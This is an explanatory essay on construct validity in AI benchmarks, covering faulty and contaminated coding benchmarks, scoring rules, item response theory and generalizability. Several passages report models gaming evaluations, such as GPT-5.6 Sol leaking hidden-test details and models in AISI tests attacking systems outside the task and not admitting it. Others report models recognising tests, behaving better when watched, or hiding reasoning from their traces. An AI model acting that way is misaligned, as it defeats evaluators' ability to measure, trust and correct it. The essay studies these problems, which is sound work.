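A pupil can solve many word problems by picking out the numbers, noticing the word "altogether" and adding. If this trick works on most of the problems on a test, a teacher may learn little from the scores about whether pupils can turn a situation into a calculation, even if the test matches the syllabus exactly. Messick therefore wanted evidence that people use the processes a test is supposed to require.

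The simplest method is to have some pupils think aloud while they work. A pupil who says "it says altogether, so I add" is using a keyword to choose the operation. But talking can change how people work, and they may be unable to describe steps that have become automatic. Recording eye movements avoids these problems because pupils don't have to explain what they are doing. A child who never looks at the passage in a reading test cannot be using it, although a child who does look may not understand it. Response times are easier to collect. At 150 words a minute, a 200-word passage takes 80 seconds to read, so a child who answers after ten seconds has not read it. A slow answer could mean careful thought or distraction. All these methods are better at ruling out the intended process than at proving that someone used it.

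Models allow experiments that would be impossible with pupils. As Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, researchers can change one detail of a question and observe the effect on the same model. If a model solves a word problem by reasoning, new names and numbers should make little difference. Bean and colleagues report that scores fell significantly on a new set of problems similar to GSM8K, and they think contamination is the likely reason. Scores could also fall because the new questions are harder, so it helps to have people solve both sets.

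Researchers can also remove part of a question. Suppose a model scores 45 per cent on four-option questions when it sees only the options. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the options must contain clues, or the model must have seen the questions before. With a reading test, researchers can remove the passage, but a good score may then reflect general knowledge. If the score falls to chance, the model needs the passage, but it may still be using it shallowly, such as by matching words.

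Many models write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud and has similar limits, since the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-6 Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its own trace. So while a shortcut that appears in a trace is good evidence that the model used it, the absence of shortcuts is weak evidence that the model reasoned as intended.

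The most direct approach is to study the model's internal activity, but outsiders rarely have the necessary access to commercial models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that this approach has so far succeeded mostly on narrow matters, such as how a model represents Paris or does addition, rather than on anything as broad as reasoning. Finding that a model represents something also doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the answer changes.

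### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model works from the bug report and the code, without seeing the tests its repair must pass. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem.

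In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's problems and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). At least 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty. The audit covered problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so it was likely to find tests that reject good repairs. It was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad repairs, because a model would usually pass those.

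In 49 of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report. In another 26, the tests checked for changes that were not requested in the report. For example, one original repair had fixed three bugs, and the model was given a description of only one but had to pass tests for all three. Another seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

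OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It retracted that recommendation too, on 8 July according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents under human supervision reviewed these more closely and found 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), while software engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent)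 in a separate review. The true share may be higher because nobody examined the unflagged tasks as closely.

Messick's two kinds of construct-irrelevant variance make it possible to say which way each fault pushes the scores:

| Fault | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand unnecessary details | Correct repairs fail | Irrelevant difficulty |
| Tests check requirements missing from the instructions | Correct repairs fail | Irrelevant difficulty |
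| Instructions mislead or contradict the tests | A model fails for following them | Irrelevant difficulty |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete repairs pass | Irrelevant easiness |
| The model saw the repair in training | It can pass from memory | Irrelevant easiness |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of contradictory instructions from SWE-Bench Pro, in which the task specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

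Missing requirements are harder to classify because programmers often have to infer what a colleague wants from the surrounding code, so a task can fairly leave some things unstated. OpenAI's July review therefore counted a requirement as missing only if a programmer could not reasonably have inferred it.

Irrelevant easiness can partly hide irrelevant difficulty. In one problem, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the bug report did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning trace, GPT-5.2 recalled this parameter from a later version of the software. A good programmer without that memory would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For comparison, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, a gain of 30 problems.

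Something similar must have happened on SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score reached 80.3 per cent. The engineers faulted 9.4 per cent of the tasks mainly because the tests checked too little. About 25 per cent had other faults, which mostly made them harder. A model that failed all of these but passed the rest would have scored only about 75 per cent, so the best model must have passed some of the unfairly hard tasks. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

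OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The evidence for contamination is strong, but OpenAI did not publish the share of problems affected or estimate how much contamination raised any score. For other benchmarks, a review of 55 studies, quoted in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, put the inflation at roughly 6 to 40 per cent.

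These audits also show that expert judgement is limited when experts see only the questions. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 were faulty. The later reviewers knew which problems models kept failing, and in July they could also consult the models' attempts. Most outsiders have only the total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should publish every question and response along with the totals, because an average doesn't reveal faulty questions or shortcuts.

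### Models that recognize a test

Most drivers keep to the speed limit with an examiner in the car. The examiner learns that they can drive safely, but not how often they do so when alone. Safety tests of AI models have the same problem if a model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, treat this as a problem of validity and cite Messick. They propose measuring the difference

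D = P(test) − P(use)

where P(test) is how often a model does something in test-like conditions and P(use) is how often it does the same thing in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test cases, and the developer's limit for ordinary use is 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests that D is about −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent. The model would pass the test and still be well over the limit. Running the same test more times would not reveal this, because it would only make the 5 per cent more precise.

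There is good evidence that models recognize tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of recognition on about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1 per cent in real conversations whose users had agreed to the study. Explicit mentions of being tested may be less common than these internal signs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report published with the model, reports such mentions in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, but the figures come from different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

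It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They trained models not to act covertly, which made covert behaviour rarer but also made the models more aware of being tested. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the models recognising the tests.

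Other studies found weaker effects. In work by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. The kind of test a model suspects may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that think their abilities are being tested from models that think their safety is being tested, and links belief in an ability test to greater compliance with requests. A single rate of awareness combines both beliefs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, also separates recognizing a test from changing behaviour because of it.

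Developers now face this problem in their system cards. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures, but its outputs also contained significantly more mentions of being tested than those of earlier models. These two facts don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a clearer case. OpenAI gave it very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the software that ran the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the cases. This weakens the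 result but does not refute it, because Astra also avoided the shortcut when its trace did not mention grading, as one would expect of a better-behaved model. However, it may have recognized the test without writing that down. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Evaluators have tried suppressing a model's internal signals that it is being tested, then running the test again. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, this made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* cites findings that these signals overlap with those for what the user wants, and that unrelated changes to a model's activity can have as much effect. The model's greater willingness to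 help with misuse may have come from disturbing something else.

Evaluators sometimes decide that a test cannot support any conclusion. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test involving blackmail and attempted murder because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often recognized the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator has since declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

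Even so, a test that a model recognizes can support some claims. If the model does something dangerous in the test, that shows it is capable of doing it. If models tend to behave better when watched, the rate of bad behavior in the test is a minimum for ordinary use. Developers most want to claim that the model will rarely behave badly once people are using it, and that claim needs further evidence.

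### Tests built for people

Developers also give models examinations, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires written for people. Sühr and colleagues argue that a model's scores cannot be interpreted in the same way as a person's. The makers of a psychological test choose its questions and check its scoring on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A model does not belong to that population, and the attribute the test measures may not exist in a model in the same form as in people.

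A score on a personality questionnaire can easily mislead. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and some statements are reversed, so that agreeing with "I am usually quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. Suppose half the statements are reversed and a model answers 4 to everything. It gets 4 points for each ordinary statement and 6 − 4 = 2 for each reversed one, an average of 3. In one large sample, people's averages on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. The model's average therefore looks like a human score, even though its answers didn't depend on the content of the statements.

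Sühr and colleagues therefore want researchers to test for measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way in two groups. In a simple version, a person's answer X to a question depends on the trait T:

X = a + bT + e

Here a is the starting level, b is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and e is chance error. People and models with the same T should give the same range of answers, which requires the same a and b in both groups. For the model that always answers 4, b is zero. Researchers can estimate these values from many sets of answers. If the values differ between people and models, the same score means different things in the two groups.

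The argument also applies to professional examinations. Bar examiners need not test whether law graduates invent court cases, because those who pass have almost certainly learned not to. Examiners can't assume the same of a model. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up.

Freiesleben replies that theories of human ability are a sensible place to start. People will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so a definition that begins from human psychology is less likely to mislead them. Psychologists also have a well-supported theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities, such as working memory. Researchers can check whether the same relations hold among models and revise the theory if they don't. Some studies suggest that models can be strong at reasoning and weak at working memory, which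 would be surprising in a person. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks before the theory, because benchmarks are less mature in design than psychological tests. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) also accepts cognitive tests written for people and offers 14 methodological considerations for using them on models.

The two positions are fairly close. Sühr and colleagues would accept a human construct if there were substantial evidence that it applied to models, and Freiesleben does not think existing human tests can simply be reused, partly because their questions may be in the models' training data. But the evidence Sühr and colleagues ask for is hard to get, because it requires a representative sample of models, and many of the thousands on public leaderboards are variants of a few originals.

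Their objection is strongest when someone treats a score as a measure of a model's intelligence or personality. It matters less for a narrow claim about what a model can do. A firm that wants a model to answer tax questions can reasonably use the examination for tax advisers, because the questions are relevant whoever answers them. But the firm should also test what the examiners took for granted in people, such as whether the model admits when it does not know a rule.

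## Checking the scoring and how far the score generalizes

Good tasks can still produce a misleading score if the scoring rule does not suit the construct. Messick called a good match between rule and construct "structural fidelity", a term he took from Loevinger. Even with a suitable rule, a score may not generalize to other tasks, occasions or markers, or to other scaffolds if the test-taker is an AI model.

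### Adding up the parts

Ben could enter calculus without answering any equation questions correctly on the college's algebra test, because high marks on fractions and exponents could make up for it in his total. Using a total makes sense when one skill can stand in for another, as in a general knowledge quiz, where a contestant who knows nothing about opera can win the points back on rivers. A minimum score on every part is better when failure in one part makes the whole job go wrong. For example, a lifeguard who cannot resuscitate anyone should not pass, however well they swim.

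There are also rules in between. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a whole family of averages to AI models' scores in different areas of ability:

M = [(1/k) Σ xᵢᵖ]^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is the score in one area, k is the number of areas, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls to 0, M becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Suppose model A scores 90 in three areas and 10 in a fourth, while model B scores 60 in all four:

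| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |

Model A wins only on the ordinary average, which is the rule most leaderboards use. Using the lowest score has a drawback too, since it changes only when a model improves in its weakest area. The paper suggests plotting the result for a range of values of p to show how much the ranking depends on the rule. That is more transparent than a single average, but researchers would still need a theory of how the abilities combine to know which value of p is right. A company that needs only the three things model A does well can ignore all four rules and look at the separate scores.

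### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A scoring rule also has to define success. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had trouble with this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, a measure it had proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

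P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the expert's time on a task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The rule assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, which is a claim about the structure of the construct.

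METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol the enlarged set of software tasks that it had introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those runs:

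| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

An invented example shows how one set of runs can give such different results. A model attempts 20 tasks that each take an expert 16 hours. It solves six, fails six and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the time horizon is above 16 hours. If the evaluator drops the eight runs, the rate is 50 per cent and the time horizon is 16 hours, but that figure is based on only 12 runs.

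METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Dropping them could also overstate the model's ability if it cheated mainly on tasks it could not otherwise do. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

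The best scoring rule depends partly on how the score is interpreted. A firm that wants to know how long a task it can give the model and have done honestly should count cheating as failure, and 11.3 hours is a reasonable but imprecise estimate for that purpose. The same figure may be much too low as an estimate of the most the model could do.

METR instead based its conclusion about risk on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It believed from this evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not expect the model to fully automate AI research or to reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This is a sensible use of the available evidence, but it is weaker than a direct measurement because the scores came from the developer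 and a trend cannot rule out a sudden jump. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, and the rules limited which systems they could attack. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested had attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the task, including the one they were running on. When a setup error by AISI made one task impossible to solve, the model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own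 infrastructure.

Many of these cheating attempts failed. AISI reads the transcripts of its published evaluations by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. But its figures for attempts are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, because they did not reliably admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

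Cheating rates differ between models; The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear trend with ability and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. Because the rates differ, an evaluator who misses the cheating may rank a dishonest model above a better one, whereas equal gains from cheating would leave the ranking unchanged.

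### Whether one number is enough

Someone who reports a single score as a measure of an ability assumes that one ability largely explains the answers. Researchers can test this with the answers to individual questions. Item response theory, which test developers have used on people for decades, estimates each test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out a common version for multiple-choice questions:

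P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. For example, a five-option question has a c of 0.2. If its difficulty is 0 and a is 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of −0.5 has a 50 per cent chance. If a is 3, the chances are 85 and 35 per cent, so the answer is much stronger evidence of which model is better.

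If one ability is enough to explain performance on a test, then among test-takers of equal ability, success on one question should not predict success on another. Suppose among pupils with the same estimated ability in mathematics, those who solve one geometry problem solve a second 80 per cent of the time, and those who fail the first solve the second only 40 per cent of the time. The pupils must differ in something besides general mathematical ability, probably in geometry, and a single total score does not show this difference.

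Factor analysis applies similar reasoning to scores on whole tasks. It models each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus a task-specific error, and researchers use it to estimate how many factors the data require. Kearns applied it to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult reasoning puzzles. In the standard analysis, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Other researchers had found a similar factor and called it "artificial general ability". Kearns noticed that the factor rose with model size, measured by the number of parameters, and suspected that it was a proxy for size.

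Kearns therefore built a new version that included each model's size explicitly and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with the S-shaped curve of item response theory. On this curve, for example, a rise from 85 to 95 per cent on a four-option test counts as more than twice as large as one from 50 to 60 per cent. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and a feel for meaning (such as detecting sarcasm), and to keeping track of things over several steps.

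This is a good reason not to treat one large factor as a general ability, but the evidence for Kearns's explanation is weaker. When Kearns added the curve without size, the three factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as before. So the curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. On average, the new version predicted scores on left-out tasks better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kearns also kept every model with complete results, whereas an earlier study of the same leaderboard had cut 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones.

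*BenchMIRT*, published by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, analyzes benchmark results question by question, using a form of item response theory that allows for several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten about safety and six about reasoning, without labelling which were which. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. Repeating the analysis gave the same two each time.

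Most benchmarks matched their intended dimension, but BBQ and WMDP did not. BBQ, a test of social bias usually grouped with safety benchmarks, was much more closely related to general reasoning. One of its questions is about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a taxi, and a model may get it wrong through prejudice or because it lost track of who was who. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, was also more closely related to reasoning, but models that reasoned better tended to get worse safety scores. Failing to supply the knowledge counts as the desired result, so a model can look safe through ignorance. If both scores were added to a safety total, incompetence could make a model look less safe on BBQ and safer on WMDP.

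A different set of benchmarks can produce different dimensions. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three dimensions: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Together these explained 77 per cent of the variation between models. Safety can therefore look like a single dimension when researchers analyze it alongside six reasoning benchmarks, but split into several when they analyze it alone. In both this study and Ai2's, the names of the dimensions are the researchers' interpretations of the patterns.

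Some of the eight benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench rewards refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones that sound dangerous, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A model that refuses everything might score 100 on HarmBench and 0 on OR-Bench-Hard, and a model that refuses nothing might score the reverse. Both would average 50, although one is useless and the other is dangerous, so in this case reporting the two scores separately is plainly better than averaging them.

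### How many tasks, and in how many scaffolds

Messick held that evidence about generalizability sets the boundaries of what a score means. He also pointed out that long, realistic tasks show in depth how someone works, but a test has time for only a few of them, so it covers less of the construct.

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed in the early 1970s, makes the conflict measurable. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, it divides error among its sources, such as tasks, raters and occasions, where older methods treat all error as one lump. The following figures are invented. Many models attempt the same tasks once each, and score 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance between the models' true success rates is 0.010, which means that they typically differ from the average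 by about 10 percentage points. A further variance of 0.150 comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and from chance. Averaging over n tasks divides this second part by n, so the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between models is

G = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.150/n)

This is the generalizability coefficient, which is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores on this set of tasks and their scores on another set of the same size. It is 0.40 with 10 tasks, 0.77 with 50, and 0.97 with 500. An evaluator who can run only ten week-long projects will learn a lot about how the models handled those projects, but can't confidently rank the models.

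Now suppose the evaluator ran everything in one scaffold but wants to draw conclusions about the models in any reasonable scaffold. Some models suit this scaffold better than others, which adds a variance of 0.004, or typically about 6 percentage points for a model. Every task used the same scaffold, so averaging over tasks does not reduce this part:

G = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.004 + 0.150/500) ≈ 0.70

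Even with unlimited tasks, the coefficient would reach only 0.71. Running 50 tasks in each of five scaffolds divides the 0.004 by five and raises the coefficient to at least 0.72, with half as many runs as before.

The coefficient changes if the evaluator wants a narrower conclusion. A company that will use only this scaffold wants to know which model works best in it, so a good fit between model and scaffold is part of what it is measuring. The coefficient is then 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.0003), or 0.98. It applies only to comparisons between models. If a scaffold raised every model's score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same, but a claim that some model repairs 80 per cent of bugs would depend on the scaffold.

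An evaluator can estimate these variances from a pilot and work out which design gives the most precision for the money. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying in the pilot whatever will vary in real use.

### Measured effects of scaffolds and providers

Real scaffolds can affect scores at least as much as the invented one. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent. But in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), two models did no better in their developers' commercial coding products than in METR's default scaffolds. The size of the effect therefore depends on the benchmark and the scaffolds compared. Epoch AI recommends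 using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading products to find out the most a model can do.

The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent with some providers and below 40 per cent with others. The causes were mostly mundane, such as refused connections and answers that broke off early, which Epoch AI counted as wrong in this comparison. Messick would call this irrelevant difficulty, and an evaluator can remove much of it by reading the error messages.

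Differences in the wording of the prompt seem to matter less on this benchmark. Epoch AI found scores between 74 and 80 per cent for one model when it varied the prompt and the amount of randomness in the model's answers. With only 198 questions, the standard error of a score near 77 per cent is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03

or 3 points, so chance alone could produce such a spread.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on scaffolds and safety. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored answers in all. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in the results, against 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark, but a scaffold can still have large effects on individual models. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies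 of the model and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it changed the average result by just 0.2 percentage points, even though Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

This is partly because the scaffold usually removed the answer options before passing the question on, which turned a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that this change of format and the new scoring it required shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks.

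The generalizability coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.25, mainly because the models ranked differently on different benchmarks. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 0 to 0.88, because six models are too few to show how much models in general differ. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such a score to decide whether to release a model. The wide interval supports this conclusion but doesn't show that the score is worthless. Gringras estimates that even 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to about 0.51.

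### Judges and repeated runs

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge open-ended answers, and relying on one judge creates the same problem as relying on one scaffold. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 judgements in which nine AI judges rated answers from 0 to 5. Some judges consistently favoured some systems more than other judges did. On prompts from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, this disagreement kept the coefficient for a single judge from rising above 0.60, however many prompts Anand added. With the six most up-to-date judges, the limit was 0.80, so the limit depends on which judges an evaluator would accept.

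Changing the judges' task helped much more. When Anand showed the judges two answers and asked which was better, the limit rose to 0.99. With this method, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but an evaluator can correct for this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

Models and judges can also give different results when they repeat the same task. To measure this, Anand had each judge rate every answer three times, and at first found that 99.8 per cent of the repeats were identical. Anand then discovered that the service relaying the requests had been storing the first reply and sending it back, so these repeats did not measure the judges' consistency. Fewer than one in four of the 628 papers Anand examined stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

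The simplest check on judges is how often they agree, but the raw figure can mislead. If two judges each pass 90 per cent of answers at random, they will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. For judges who agree on 85 per cent of answers, Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

or little better than chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of this kind. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

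High agreement would not show that the judges were right either, since they may all reward length instead of quality. Caban gives the example of an agent tested on simulated customers who do not talk like real ones. The judges may all agree on how well it did, but the score may still be weak evidence of how it would treat real customers.

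## Checking the score against other measures and outcomes

To learn how an agent will treat real customers, the company that built it has to compare the agent's score with something outside the test. Messick called this the external aspect of validity. The outside measure might be another test of the same construct, a test of a different construct, or a criterion such as the number of complaints.

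### Two traits and two methods

Two measures can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. If one teacher rates both the reading and the honesty of a class, the ratings may agree because the teacher likes some pupils more than others. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore treated every test as a combination of a trait (an attribute of the person) and a method, such as a questionnaire or a rating, both of which affect the score. To separate their effects, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and arranges all the correlations in a grid called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

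Suppose two schools measure reading and mathematics with written tests and teachers' ratings. Each pupil has four scores, which give six correlations of three kinds. Let t be the share of the variance in each score due to the trait, m the share due to the method, and c the correlation between the two traits. The rest of the variance is due to chance. For simplicity, t and m are the same for all four scores within each school, and the effects of the two methods are uncorrelated. In both schools, c is 0.5. In school A, t is 0.60 and m is 0.10, while in school B, t is 0.30 and m is 0.50.

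| What the two scores share | Example | Correlation | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | Reading test and reading rating | t | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Method only | Reading rating and mathematics rating | tc + m | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Neither | Reading test and mathematics rating | tc | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Correlations in the top row should be the highest, because they come from two independent attempts to measure the same thing. Those in the bottom row should be the lowest, but not zero here, because good readers tend to be good at mathematics too. The middle row minus the bottom row gives m, the method effect. In school B it is so large that a teacher's ratings of two subjects correlate far more strongly than a test and a rating of the same subject. Someone who looked only at reliability would still prefer school B's scores, because chance accounts for 20 per cent of their variance,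 compared with 30 per cent in school A.

Campbell and Fiske wanted the values in the top row to be clearly above zero, above the bottom row and, ideally, above the middle row. They also wanted the pattern of relationships among traits to be the same whichever methods a researcher used. School B's top row is clearly above zero and above the bottom row, but not above the middle row. Most of the published data Campbell and Fiske found had the same fault.

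In one example, researchers interviewed 57 people about their fathers, their bosses and their peers. Attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to bosses correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with attitudes to peers, who have no authority. When the researchers measured attitudes to bosses again with a checklist of adjectives, the results correlated −0.10 with the interview results. The 0.64 correlation probably came from measuring both attitudes by interview.

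Agreement between two very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity only as the methods become more different. Agreement between two multiple-choice tests of reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of validity than agreement between a multiple-choice test and a set of written proofs. If two methods disagree, both may be poor, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. Discriminant evidence is never complete. A researcher can show that a measure of social poise differs from a measure of artistic interest, but the social poise measure may still turn out to measure leadership.

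### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

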